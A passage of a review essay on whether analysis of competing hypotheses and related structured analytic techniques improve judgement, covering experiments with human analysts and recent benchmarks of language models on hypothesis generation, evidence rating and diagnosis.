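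The researchers measured confirmation bias by testing whether people who favoured a hypothesis went on to rate the next batch of evidence as more supportive of it. Among participants with no experience of analysis, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among the former analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The journal version of the experiment, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008), reported as its main finding that ACH significantly reduced the bias only in people without intelligence experience.

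That result should be treated with more caution than it usually is. It compares seven novices who used ACH with five who did not. The statistical test treats each person's nine pairs of ratings as separate observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. ACH users also scored each item of evidence as they read it, while the others scored all sixty items after giving their final opinions. The researchers checked whether the delay mattered, but only among the experienced participants.

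A less well-known finding from the same data is more encouraging. Participants sometimes read support or opposition into items that the researchers considered neutral. Without ACH, they saw support in 61 of 78 such cases, compared with 53 of 101, or about half, with ACH. ACH seems to have reduced this tilt towards support, although it did not make people misread neutral items less often. The tilt was an error but not confirmation bias, because it was no stronger for a person's favourite hypothesis.

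Later attempts to find a benefit have failed. According to Karvetski and Mandel, Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order of evidence. Her participants used the version that the Cabinet Office teaches to British analysts, on a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, so the task is hard to dismiss as artificial. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020) reports an experiment on criminal evidence in which both groups, if anything, leaned towards the suspect's innocence. Neither group showed the bias that ACH was meant to reduce, and the participants seem not to have applied the method properly.

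### The other techniques

Stephen Coulthart, who reviewed the research on twelve core techniques in 2017, was much more positive about analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). He judged it effective and the evidence for it highly credible. Most of the experiments described here came later, but the earlier ones, with two dozen participants and mixed results, were weak evidence for his conclusion.

Devil's advocacy may backfire. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which it did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and in some cases left them more confident in the view they already preferred. One possible reason is that everyone knows the advocate is playing a part. If a group still agrees after hearing a colleague argue dutifully against the consensus, it may feel its confidence is justified.

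Real disagreement may work better. *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) found that groups whose members started with different views showed less bias than groups that began in agreement. But the study had only nine groups of three students, and because every group used a shared version of ACH, it cannot show what ACH itself contributed.

Even less evidence supports key assumptions checks and red-cell analysis. Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether individual techniques reduce the errors they target, and nobody seems to have tested either of these the way ACH has been tested. The nearest support comes from research on simpler exercises, such as a 1984 experiment cited by Dhami and colleagues. People in that experiment were less inclined to discount conflicting evidence if they first imagined how they would have reacted had it pointed the other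 way. An assumptions check involves something similar, but the analyst must first find the assumption, which may well be harder.

The intelligence agencies could have filled some of these gaps from their own files. In a small pilot for RAND, Artner and colleagues read a sample of finished reports from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. The minority that used structured techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications. This is the best evidence from real intelligence work that the techniques help, but it is weak. Analysts who choose to use a technique may be more thorough anyway, or may have had more time. The reviewers also could not always tell whether an analyst had used a technique, or whether the report would have been the same without it. RAND describes the pilot's results as not definitive.

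### The case for using them anyway

Defenders reasonably reply to some of this criticism that accuracy was never the only purpose. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer's chapter on the method, recommends it particularly for controversial questions, where analysts want to leave an "audit trail" of what they considered. This record would be useful even if the method didn't make analysts right more often, because an official who disagrees with a judgement can use it to find the assumption or evidence at issue.

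The tribe experiment gives some idea of how well the trail records an analyst's reasoning. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that did not match their own revised table. Among the other analysts, the conclusion matched the working in all 16 cases where the researchers could tell. Some of the nine may have been overruling a bad score, as Heuer told them to, but then the table does not record the real reason for their judgement. Dhami and colleagues also found only one ACH user who had applied the rating scale consistently. RAND's reviewers similarly complained that some of the published reports did not make the logic behind the technique clear to the reader.

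Still, the researchers could spot these mismatches only because the analysts had written down their working, and a supervisor could have spotted them the same way. Nobody has properly tested whether reviewers catch more mistakes when they see an ACH table than when they see an ordinary written argument. That experiment would be cheap to run and would test the defence much more directly than anything done so far.

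The other common defence is that laboratory tasks are too unlike real work. Dhami and colleagues answer that if ACH does not help with a tidy problem, there is little reason to expect it to help with a messy one. That conclusion is premature, because experiments have hardly tested the part of the method most likely to matter in a case like India's nuclear tests, which is thinking of the explanation nobody has proposed. The tribe experiment gave everyone the full list of explanations at the start, and all 25 analysts in the comparison group considered all four tribes, so it could not show whether ACH stops people from settling on the first good explanation. The Iowa and graffiti experiments also supplied the hypotheses.

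The objection is less convincing for bias. The chapter *Predicting Serial Position Effects* pools earlier experiments and finds no compelling evidence that confirmation bias or order effects work differently in intelligence tasks than in others. These effects seem to depend on conditions such as how much information people get and whether they must rely on memory, so a good experiment should vary those conditions.

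Researchers can also measure improvements in judgement on real questions. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training module in four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Participants gave probabilities for actual world events, and the researchers scored them by the squared gap between the probability and what happened. Less than an hour of training improved scores by 6 to 11 per cent relative to the control group. Forecasting differs from explaining a puzzling set of reports, and the training covered more than one skill. But the tournaments were large enough to detect a modest benefit, and no one has produced a comparable result for ACH.

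### Does doing the steps well go with being right?

People who carry out a technique's steps well might be better reasoners than those who carry them out badly, even if the technique does nothing for the average user. For anyone who wants to grade a model's steps, whether this is true matters more than the average effect, but the evidence is limited and rather odd.

In the tribe experiment, ACH users were much better than the other analysts at judging which facts were useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of how much each fact helped to identify the tribe, against 0.17 for the others. Yet the ACH users who rated the facts well estimated probabilities hardly more accurately than those who rated them badly, while in the comparison group the better raters were noticeably more accurate. The researchers had not predicted this difference and wanted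 someone to replicate it. They suspect that working across the table, one fact at a time, teaches people to judge each fact but leaves them with only a crude count for combining the facts.

Consistency looks more promising to mark. Across both groups, five analysts applied their scoring rule consistently, and four of them picked the right tribe, compared with nine of the other 29, though five people are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the result about useful facts holds up, a model could score well for spotting diagnostic evidence and still be poor at drawing a conclusion from it.

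## What happens when language models are told to use the techniques?

Since at least 2023, language models have been able to produce a neat ACH matrix and a conclusion when asked. This doesn't show that the technique helps, because the ratings may be poor and the model might have reached the same conclusion without them. To test that, researchers have to compare a model's answers with and without the technique. In HypoArena, the largest such comparison covered here, the average effect was close to zero, though a few models did much better or much worse with the technique.

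### Trials without a comparison

Coulthart, Keller and Young (2023), in *What ChatGPT Can and Can’t Do for Intelligence*, gave GPT-4 Heuer's eight steps and asked whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. They also supplied background on the war, because the model's training data ended in 2021. GPT-4 listed three hypotheses: Russia would use nuclear weapons, it would fight a conventional war, or it would use the weapons only as a bargaining tool. It filled in a matrix, favoured the third hypothesis and suggested developments to watch for. Coulthart and colleagues thought the result resembled an entry-level analyst's first draft.

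One flaw in the draft is that its hypotheses overlap. A government that threatens nuclear strikes while fighting with tanks and artillery fits both "conventional war" and "bargaining tool". Both could be true at once, so ranking one above the other means little.

Two years later, Roberts (2025), in *LLM SATs FTW*, showed security specialists some small programs that led a model through the techniques. Roberts argued that many analysts skip the techniques because they are slow, hard to learn and best done in teams, and that a model only has to beat the best person available. That standard is reasonable, but the talk gave no measurements. The ACH program took a question, such as who was behind the XZ backdoor (malicious code hidden in widely used Linux software). It then prompted the model for hypotheses, evidence about each one, and scores. The model was therefore rating evidence it had supplied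 itself, with no case file to check it against.

The sample output from Roberts's key assumptions check has a different fault. The program read a report on North Koreans who take remote computing jobs abroad, and listed one of the report's findings, that these workers use false identities and front companies, as an assumption. A hidden assumption might be that accounts sharing an address belong to the same group, and listing it would let readers question it.

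Dimyanoglu (2026), in *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, went further and built a team of AI analysts as a weekend project. Dimyanoglu had much the same complaint as Roberts, that the techniques take groups of trained people a very long time. The paper's answer to its title question is "Apparently not", but one weekend project cannot settle the question for language models in general.

### The same models with and without the techniques

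HypoArena supplies the missing comparison, using 988 cases. Experts usually write up a case only after solving it, so Zhong and colleagues had to work backwards from finished documents to the stage before anyone had reached a conclusion.

An agent running on GPT-5.4 rewrote each document as a record of what was known before the conclusion was reached. For an accident, it kept the timeline, instrument readings and maintenance history, but cut the investigators' verdict and any wording about what "caused" the event. For a research paper, it stopped at the unresolved question and could also search for literature published before the paper. Another agent checked each draft for leaked conclusions and sent back any that contained them. Experts later inspected 60 cases and passed 92 per cent, but only 80 per cent of those from biomedicine.

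This is a clever way to get a lot of realistic material, but it has weaknesses. GPT-5.4 was also one of the fifteen competitors, so it answered cases written in its own style. Zhong and colleagues set no cut-off date for the accounts of computer failures because they considered such incidents too particular for models to have memorised. That may be right for most, but some were well-known failures at large companies, and a model could remember the explanation.

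The 625 scientific cases require a single hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The other 363, from finance, computer failures and accidents, require several explanations with supporting evidence. Each model answered every case both directly and as an agent that could run several of the twelve techniques in sequence, passing the results of one to the next. The available version of ACH used Heuer's inconsistency count.

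Zhong and colleagues turned the model judge's verdicts on pairs of answers into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. In the basic method, known as Bradley–Terry, each competitor has a strength *s*, and the chance that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

An extension allows for ties. The ratings come from fitting the strengths to all the verdicts. They start from 1,500 and are meaningful only relative to each other.

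The table shows how much some of the ratings changed when the models could use the techniques. The last two columns give the average change across the three fields of each type.

| Model | All six fields | Scientific fields | Finance, computer failures, accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +88 | +33 | +144 |
| GLM-5.1 | +19 | −34 | +72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7 | +4 | +11 |
| GPT-5.4 | +6 | −11 | +24 |
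| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −44 | −54 | −34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −58 | −101 | −15 |
| Average of all fifteen models | 0 | −25 | +25 |

At the extremes, Kimi K2.5 rose from winning 12 per cent of its comparisons to 21 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 72 to 57 per cent. Eight of the fifteen models moved by less than ten points. A model's strength without the techniques was almost unrelated to how much they helped it. The rank correlation between the two was −0.10, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean that the weakest models always gained most. The results therefore don't support the idea that only weak models need a procedure. The models tested were released in early 2026 or before, and the leading ones now have successors.

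Zhong and colleagues emphasise how much the effect varies between models, but it also varies with the type of case. With the techniques, twelve of the fifteen models did worse on the scientific cases and eleven did better on the others. Intelligence services developed the techniques for problems with several possible explanations, so it makes sense that they help more with a factory explosion than with a proposal for a psychology experiment. The number of hypotheses may matter more than the subject, but HypoArena cannot separate the two because every scientific case calls for one hypothesis and every other case allows several.

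This pattern also casts doubt on the suggestion that some of the losses came from agents submitting too few of the explanations they had worked out, which Zhong and colleagues call candidate compression. It may well have hurt some answers about accidents. But most of Claude Opus 4.6's loss came from the scientific cases, where the task calls for only one hypothesis, so an agent cannot submit too few.

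The agent might still have picked the wrong hypothesis from a good list, or repeated challenges might have led it to replace a specific conjecture with a safer one. To test both ideas, the judge could rate every hypothesis in the agent's intermediate work, which would show whether the agent discarded better ones than it submitted.

The experiment also cannot show what any single technique did, since the agents chose their own combinations. Zhong and colleagues did not give the models an equal amount of extra work without the techniques, so the extra work alone may explain some of the gains.

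### What the judge was rewarding

Zhong and colleagues also had the judge score each answer separately from 1 to 5 on qualities such as insight, breadth and grounding (how far claims rest on the supplied material rather than on the model's training). These scores clustered near the top. In the scientific fields, at least 95 per cent were 4 or higher, and the averages of the best and worst entries differed by less than one point. The pairwise ratings spread the same entries over several hundred points. A judge with no correct answer to refer to seems to pick one of two answers more readily than it gives either a low mark.

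Rating points are arbitrary units, so the wider spread does not by itself make the pairwise ratings more accurate. Better evidence comes from 1,500 comparisons that human experts also judged. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.90 overall, so the experts and the judge put about 95 per cent of pairs of models in the same order. It was 0.97 in finance but only 0.53 in biomedicine, where they agreed on the order of about three-quarters of pairs. The experts did not cover accidents or computer failures, which are probably the cases most like intelligence work.

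A second model judge ranked the models similarly to the first and agreed on the top three. The two judges gave the same verdict on only 66 per cent of individual comparisons, so their ratings are much more reliable as averages over many cases than as marks for a single answer. This check covered only the models' direct answers, and the experts' ranking lists each model once, with no separate entry for its work with the techniques. There is therefore good evidence that the judge can rank models, but much less that it can measure the techniques' effect on them.

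The largest gain in the study was on the finance cases, where Kimi K2.5's pairwise rating rose by 207 points when it used the techniques. However, the same judge lowered its average score on the 1-to-5 scale from 4.01 to 3.73. Its marks for insight rose from 3.09 to 3.40, but its marks for grounding fell much further, from 4.52 to 3.66. An editor who wanted fresh ideas might still call that an improvement, but the weaker grounding would probably worry an intelligence officer.

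Neither kind of score measures whether a hypothesis is true. The benchmark contains reference answers drawn from the original documents, but the judge treats them as another anonymous entry. In the accident cases, the reference answers are not meant to be the official explanation. Zhong and colleagues told the agent that wrote them to find the investigators' probable cause and then construct hypotheses from a different angle or at a different level of detail. A model that correctly worked out why a plane crashed would get credit only for how well it argued its explanation.

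This is defensible for the task they had in mind, because investigators at the start of a case need leads worth following, and a good lead can turn out to be wrong. The judge's judgments also have some outside support, since among the machine-learning papers, the reference hypotheses did better when they came from papers accepted by a leading conference than from rejected ones. But conference reviewers are also judging quality. HypoArena can show that a technique made a model's hypotheses more or less convincing to a judge, but not that it made the model more or less likely to find the truth.

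Researchers can score whether a model's conclusions are true when a case has an answer key or when later events settle the question. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) describes a preliminary study that scored hypotheses about terrorist activity against an answer key and included both free and step-by-step instructions, but used only ten documents. In *Analytica*, Cheng, Richardson and Chin (2026) tested their system on 736 forecasting problems, mostly from economics and finance. The system breaks a claim into smaller claims, has agents estimate the probability that each is true, and combines the estimates in a weighted sum. They report that it improved accuracy by an average of 15.84 per cent. The procedure isn't one of the intelligence techniques, but the result suggests that breaking a judgement into parts can help when the parts are weighted, as they are not in Heuer's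 count.

### A matrix with an answer key

*Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested something much closer to ACH. The task comes from traditional Chinese medicine, in which a doctor examines a patient's symptoms, tongue and pulse and assigns one or more "syndromes". For each of 200 written cases that experts had labelled, the model chose from ten possible syndromes and, separately, from ten possible mechanisms behind the illness. The score measures only agreement with the experts, so the medical value of these categories does not affect the experiment.

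More than one option could be correct. The score is the number of correct options chosen, divided by the number of correct options plus the number of wrong ones chosen. If two options are correct and the model picks one of them along with a wrong one, it scores 1/(2 + 1), or a third.

The method has strict rules:

1. The model judges whether each item of evidence supports, opposes or is irrelevant to each candidate.
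2. A candidate survives if more items support it than oppose it and the key evidence supports it.
3. The model must reject at least half of the candidates, or else go back to the evidence.
4. It chooses the survivor with the most support, or several where the case allows, and writes the answer on one line in a fixed format.

Unlike ACH, this method counts supporting evidence, so a candidate cannot rank first just because little evidence counts against it. It still gives every item of evidence the same weight. Liu and colleagues added medical reference material and a prescribed order of reasoning to the matrix, then compared the whole package with direct answers.

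They also prove that the matrix should work under favourable conditions. Suppose there are ten candidates, only one of them correct, and twelve items of evidence that each support the correct candidate and oppose all the others. If the model gets each cell wrong 10 per cent of the time, their formula gives it at least an 81 per cent chance of choosing correctly. But the proof assumes that errors in different cells are independent, and a model that misunderstands a description of the tongue will probably make the same mistake for every candidate. Real evidence also seldom supports one candidate and opposes all the others.

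The results were mixed:

| Model | Syndrome, direct | Syndrome, full method | Mechanism, direct | Mechanism, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.481 | 0.365 | 0.455 | 0.335 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.551 | 0.464 | 0.523 | 0.411 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.289 | 0.556 | 0.212 | 0.482 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.443 | 0.537 | 0.298 | 0.508 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.496 | 0.576 | 0.556 | 0.524 |

The method greatly raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's overall score by helping the model to finish its answers, but there is no sign that it made finished answers better. When the model answered directly, it gave no usable answer in more than 60 per cent of cases, mostly because it reached its output limit while still reasoning. On the 43 cases where it always named a syndrome, the method lowered its score from 0.866 to 0.781. The whole gain came from the other 157 cases, where its score rose from 0.132 to 0.494.

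Even that benefit may have come partly from the length limit, which was four times as high when the model used the method. Liu and colleagues had not saved the length of each answer, so they used response times to identify answers that must have fitted within the lower limit. The gain persisted in those cases, which is fairly good evidence that the higher limit was not the main cause. The researchers could not rerun the experiment with equal limits because DeepSeek had replaced the model in September 2026.

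The fixed output format explains part of the gain. When DeepSeek V4 Flash received the list of candidates and the one-line format, without the matrix or the reference material, its syndrome score rose from 0.289 to 0.413, nearly half of the full improvement. Its mechanism score did not improve. The rest of the gain came from the matrix, the reference material and the prescribed reasoning, whose effects Liu and colleagues did not separate for this model.

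The matrix was tested separately only on Qwen3-4B, a small model that the full method made worse, and it brought no benefit. With everything except the matrix, the model scored 0.392 on syndromes and 0.343 on mechanisms. With the matrix added, it scored 0.365 and 0.335, differences small enough to be chance. The fixed format did the most damage by itself, cutting the syndrome score from 0.481 to 0.240. So the format helped a model that often failed to answer, but it hurt Qwen3-4B, which nearly always answered.

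The rule about rejecting candidates may have been too lenient. The models chose too many syndromes in about 30 per cent of cases. When Liu and colleagues required Qwen3-4B to reject three-quarters of the candidates, its scores rose slightly, but they were still lower than when it answered directly, and this was a single run.

For Kimi K3, the main benefit was consistency. Its direct scores on syndromes ranged from 0.245 to 0.636 over three runs, while its scores with the method barely changed. But taking a majority vote over the three direct runs was much simpler and scored higher, with 0.631 on syndromes and 0.596 on mechanisms, compared with 0.576 and 0.524 for the method. This suggests that asking an erratic model the same question three times can provide some of the benefit of a structured technique. HypoArena has no comparison of this kind.

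The method looked better when Liu and colleagues adapted it to check the premises of 243 mathematical word problems into which other researchers had inserted false statements. False premises reduced DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 98.6 to 94.7 per cent on problems it could solve with correct ones. A plain instruction to correct any errors raised accuracy to 96.0 per cent, and the structured check raised it to 99.6 per cent. These differences are small, and the task was easy for the model, but the structure did improve answers that could be marked right or wrong. Checking an equation against itself and its neighbours is also a much better-defined task than deciding whether a pale tongue counts against a diagnosis.

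Liu and colleagues defend the method mainly as a way to make a model's reasoning open to inspection, rather than for its accuracy. This is close to Heuer's argument for an audit trail. A doctor could look up which symptom led the model to reject a syndrome. That is only useful if the matrix reflects how the model reached its answer, and the British trainees who used ACH often reached conclusions that did not match their own tables. In a separate set of 539 insomnia cases, 93.5 per cent of the model's written reasoning compared or eliminated candidates one by one. This shows that the model went through the steps, but they may not have determined its answer.

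### When the matrix does not pick a winner

A matrix can also be useful when it favours no hypothesis. Vink and colleagues illustrate this with GroundWork, a system they built to construct arguments from documents. In one scenario, an analyst uses five public assessments by government agencies and RAND to examine whether the United States can close its supply gap in rare-earth magnets within five years. GroundWork finds relevant passages, marks whether each supports or attacks the answers "can" and "cannot", and ranks the passages by how well they separate the two answers.

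Most of the evidence in the scenario is compatible with either success or failure. The documents describe limited American production, dependence on China and some opportunities to build new capacity. The analyst concludes that the answer depends on how fast the United States and its allies can expand processing and manufacturing, and records some milestones to watch, in line with Heuer's advice. A summary might instead have confidently predicted failure because the list of problems was long. But Vink and colleagues wrote the scenario to demonstrate their system, and they did not test whether people or models reach better judgements with it.

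Their medical scenario shows how easily the same display could mislead. A researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, and GroundWork finds sixteen items in favour and four against, but twelve of the sixteen come from mouse studies. In the human trial, tumours shrank in 27.7 per cent of patients given the drug with an existing treatment and in 36.0 per cent of those given the existing treatment alone. The researcher discovers the problem only after colouring the items by source.

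## Do models consider enough explanations, and use the evidence that separates them?

When ACH leads a model to the wrong answer, the true explanation might be missing from the table, some ratings might be wrong, or the model might never have looked for the evidence that would have settled the question. Comparing final answers, as HypoArena does, cannot show which of these happened. Researchers have tested several of the skills ACH requires separately, mostly with scientific puzzles and invented search problems. None of these experiments asked a model to carry out ACH, so they are evidence only about its component skills.

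The models judged a result well once they had each explanation's predictions. They were much less reliable at working out those predictions themselves, and some were poor at looking for the result.

### Listing the explanations

Nobody knows how many explanations fit a real intelligence case, so it is impossible to say how many a model has missed. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using puzzles for which a computer can list every valid answer. In one, the model sees stacks of blocks from directly above and has to propose how they are built. Blocks cannot float, but the view from above does not show how high each stack is.

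Suppose there is one stack, and it can be up to five blocks high. There are then five valid answers. A model makes five proposals: two blocks, one block, two blocks, two blocks again, and a block hanging in mid-air. Chen and colleagues would score it on three measures:

- Validity is the share of proposals that fit the evidence. Four of the five do, so validity is 80 per cent.
- Uniqueness is the share of proposals that do not repeat an earlier one, whether or not they are valid. Three are new, so uniqueness is 60 per cent.
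- Recovery is the share of all the valid answers that the model found. It found two of the five, so recovery is 40 per cent.

The other puzzles involved networks of cause and effect, and logical formulas linking parents' traits to a child's. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 found almost every valid answer in the original block and network puzzles, so Chen and colleagues gave these three models larger ones, with 125 valid block structures or 160 valid networks. Every answer the models proposed was still valid, but they found only between 58 and 79 per cent of the valid answers because they repeated themselves.

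The models made as many proposals as there were valid answers. With that many picks, a program that chose at random from the complete list of valid answers, with no memory of its earlier picks, would recover about 63 per cent of them. Grok-4 recovered only 58 per cent of the networks, even though it could see its earlier proposals. The program has an advantage, though, because it starts with the complete list and the models had to construct every answer.

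On the hardest formulas, validity fell as well. GPT-5 scored 65 per cent for validity and 48 per cent for recovery. GPT-4o, an older model, scored slightly higher for validity, at 68 per cent, but only 14 per cent for recovery. Someone who checked only whether each proposal fitted the facts would have ranked GPT-4o above GPT-5.

Chen and colleagues explain the repetition with a simple formula. If there are M valid explanations, and p(h) is the chance that the model proposes explanation h on any one try, the expected recovery after N independent tries is:

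E[recovery] = (1/M) × Σ [1 − (1 − p(h))^N]

The sum runs over all the valid explanations, and the term in square brackets is the chance that the model proposes h at least once. Suppose there are 100 valid explanations and the model makes 100 tries. If it is equally likely to propose each explanation, it should find about 63. If five of them share 99 per cent of the probability and the other 95 share the remaining 1 per cent, it should find about six. Tripling the tries would raise that only to about eight.

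The formula does not describe the experiment exactly, because a model that can see its earlier proposals is not making independent tries. Asking for more proposals also did not help much in practice. When Chen and colleagues tripled the number of proposals on the hardest formulas, recovery rose by 2 points for Claude Opus 4 but fell by 1 point for GPT-4o and by 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Making the models' choice of words more random brought no consistent gain.

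Heuer thought more than seven hypotheses might be unmanageable, so an analyst would not want 160, and which ones the models missed matters more than how many. In one comparison on the formula puzzle, none of the seven models found a valid formula with more than three logical operators. Asking for formulas of a stated complexity raised Grok-4's recovery of these more complex formulas from zero to 17 per cent, but it lowered GPT-5's overall recovery by 8 points and DeepSeek-R1's from 26 to 6 per cent. If the same preference for simple answers carries over to intelligence cases, which nobody has shown, models would tend to leave out explanations involving deception, because these usually need an extra step in which the adversary makes one activity look like another.

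The results on real data were less uniform. Chen and colleagues took published experiments on which combinations of disabled genes kill yeast, and listed the logical rules that fitted the results. GPT-5 and Grok-4 found all of the rules. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 3.3 found none because all their proposals were invalid, which is a different failure from repeating valid rules.

Models also do better at recognising an explanation than at producing one. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 27 existing sets of problems about finding the best explanation. In a set of everyday stories, models picked the intended explanation from a list 85 per cent of the time, but produced it only 38 per cent of the time when they had to write their own. In another set, on causes and effects, the figures were 83 and 48 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the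 test method, because a guess from a list of two is right half the time. The model judge also compared each written explanation with a single reference answer, so it may have failed some good alternatives.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) argues, by contrast, that finding candidate explanations is often the easy part. Models read descriptions of how another language model had behaved and guessed the cause. For every pairing of model and behaviour, the cause that earlier researchers had reported was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. If this is typical, models most need to improve at telling hypotheses apart. But somebody had already thought of these causes, and missing a hypothesis does the most damage when nobody else has thought of it either.

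Analysts also need new explanations when the facts change. *Counter-Hypothesis Generation* (Abdolmaleki, Maladry and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a premise is altered and the model must produce a hypothesis that fits the new version. This task is close to what analysts do in a key assumptions check. The paper reports notable limitations in OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both 2025 models, on a test set annotated by a single expert. The task should be tested on a larger scale with current models.

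### Rating a single cell

The closest direct comparison between a model and a person at filling in the cells of an ACH table concerns the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988 after its crew mistook the plane for an attacking F-14 fighter. Psychologists had earlier modelled the captain's decision by hand-rating how consistent pairs of statements were with each other. For *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, ChatGPT 4 rated the same pairs, with parts of the official report as background.

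*Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) describes this case as one in which ChatGPT 4 outperformed a skilled human. The evidence for this is thin, because it rests on the four pairs where the ratings differed most, and the researcher who ran the comparison judged who was right. Two of the four were not really errors of judgement. The earlier researchers knew that "Track 4131 was an F-14" and "Track 4131 was taking off" are compatible, but they had entered the pair as inconsistent for technical reasons to do with their model.

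One of the other two pairs the hypothesis that the aircraft intended to attack with the fact that it did not answer radio warnings. ChatGPT pointed out that technical failures or misunderstandings could explain the silence. This is a good reason to treat the silence as weak evidence, since an airliner might be silent too, but it doesn't suggest that an attacker would have answered. A model that lowers its consistency rating for this reason confuses how well the evidence fits a hypothesis with how well it separates that hypothesis from its rivals. Judging how well it separates them requires comparing cells along a row.

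In the last pair, ChatGPT sensibly counted the absence of reported navigation and communication signals against an airliner, since airliners normally give them off. But the Vincennes case is famous, and the model's training data very probably included accounts of how it ended.

Huntsman and Thomas also ran a small test with a reliable answer key. They generated statements such as "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold" and "the kitchen is hot and the bedroom is hot", and asked models which pairs agreed, conflicted or were unrelated. Models trained to reason at length, such as o1-mini, did well from a single prompt. The answers follow from logic alone, since a hot kitchen cannot be cold. Ambiguous evidence is less conclusive, because an army can attack without its field hospitals, for example. Neither of the two tests shows how well current models rate ambiguous evidence, because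 this one contains no ambiguity and the other, which is even smaller, has no independent answer key.

### Finding evidence and using it

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, gave models a problem in which the researchers could calculate exactly how useful each piece of evidence was. They built artificial organisms, each with twenty invented genes that switched one another on and off, three outside signals, and three visible traits. Each organism had one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The model could run up to 31 experiments, boosting, reducing or blocking genes or turning on signals to see how the traits responded. Afterwards it had to name the fault and then propose a treatment.

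Seven models each worked on sixty organisms, and all seven were better at treating the organisms than at diagnosing them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both restored healthy traits in all twenty organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55 per cent of them and Sonnet 35 per cent. This is possible because changing a gene further along the chain can cancel out the fault without correcting it. Similarly, an official who judged analysts only by whether their advice worked would not notice when their explanations were wrong.

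The models could have done better, since the available experiments were enough to identify the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms. Each model was right about as often in its longer sessions as in its shorter ones, so running more experiments made little difference.

Gogleva and colleagues then asked whether the models looked for diagnostic evidence. They call an experiment discriminating if the true fault and a rival fault would produce different results. Of the experiments the models chose, 24.1 per cent were discriminating, compared with 19.2 per cent of experiments chosen at random. The difference is too consistent across organisms to be due to chance, but it is small.

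This comparison is somewhat harsh on the models. The researchers needed the organism's full wiring to work out which experiments would separate rival explanations, and the models had no access to it. An early experiment that reveals how a gene works may also be worth running even if it doesn't separate any explanations.

The failure to use evidence is more striking. In 91 per cent of sessions where evidence that separates the explanations was available, the model ran at least one experiment that produced it before giving a diagnosis. It was right in only 30 per cent of those sessions. These results were usually simple, and the model typically ran another sixteen experiments after seeing the first one. In one session, three results in a row fitted the true fault better than a fault in gene G008, but the model ran fourteen more experiments and then diagnosed G008.

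Thirty per cent is far better than guessing, since there were around forty possible faults. The 91 per cent overstates how often a model had all the evidence it needed, because one discriminating result may rule out one rival and leave another. But telling rivals apart does not seem to have been the models' only difficulty. In 14 organisms, there was no rival to rule out, because only the true fault fitted the traits that the model saw at the start. The models diagnosed those organisms correctly 31 per cent of the time, which is no better than the rest.

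To find which step failed, Gogleva and colleagues had all seven models answer questions about records of real sessions, with varying amounts of help. Nearly all the sessions were by Claude Opus 4.6.

| What the model received | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults, and what each fault predicts | 97–100% |
| One uninformative result, with the same help | 30–53% |
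| The full record, two possible faults, and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| The full record and two possible faults, without the predictions | 51–74% |
| The full record only | 37–77% |

The models could interpret a decisive result and find it in a record of about 22 experiments. But when they had to work out for themselves what each fault would have led to, their accuracy dropped to 51 per cent, which is about chance when there are two faults to choose between.

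An analyst also works out what each explanation predicts when filling in the cells of an ACH table, if "consistent" means that the evidence is probable given the hypothesis. The result suggests that a model may fill in the table badly and then reason sensibly from it. But I am cautious about applying this to intelligence work. Models have plenty of the general knowledge needed to predict that an invading army will bring doctors, but predicting how an unfamiliar network of twenty genes will behave takes something like a simulation. The researchers also capped each answer about the full record at 1,024 tokens, or perhaps 750 words, which leaves little room to trace the effects of two faults.

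Some results were uninformative because the two faults predicted nearly the same outcome. The right answer was that the result did not help, but the models usually picked whichever prediction was numerically closer. A model with this habit would treat even evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well as slight support for one of them. When the models also had a working hypothesis to defend, they abandoned it because of an uninformative result in 5 to 13 of 43 cases.

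Models diagnosed the fault correctly 71 per cent of the time when they had pushed the faulty component both up and down, 4 per cent of the time when they had pushed it in only one direction, and never when they had not tested it. But a model that already suspects the right component will test it more thoroughly, so the two-way test may result from good reasoning rather than cause it.

The seven models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3.5. Several were already old when the study appeared in November 2026. The strongest model did far better than the weakest.

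### When the hypotheses are already on the table

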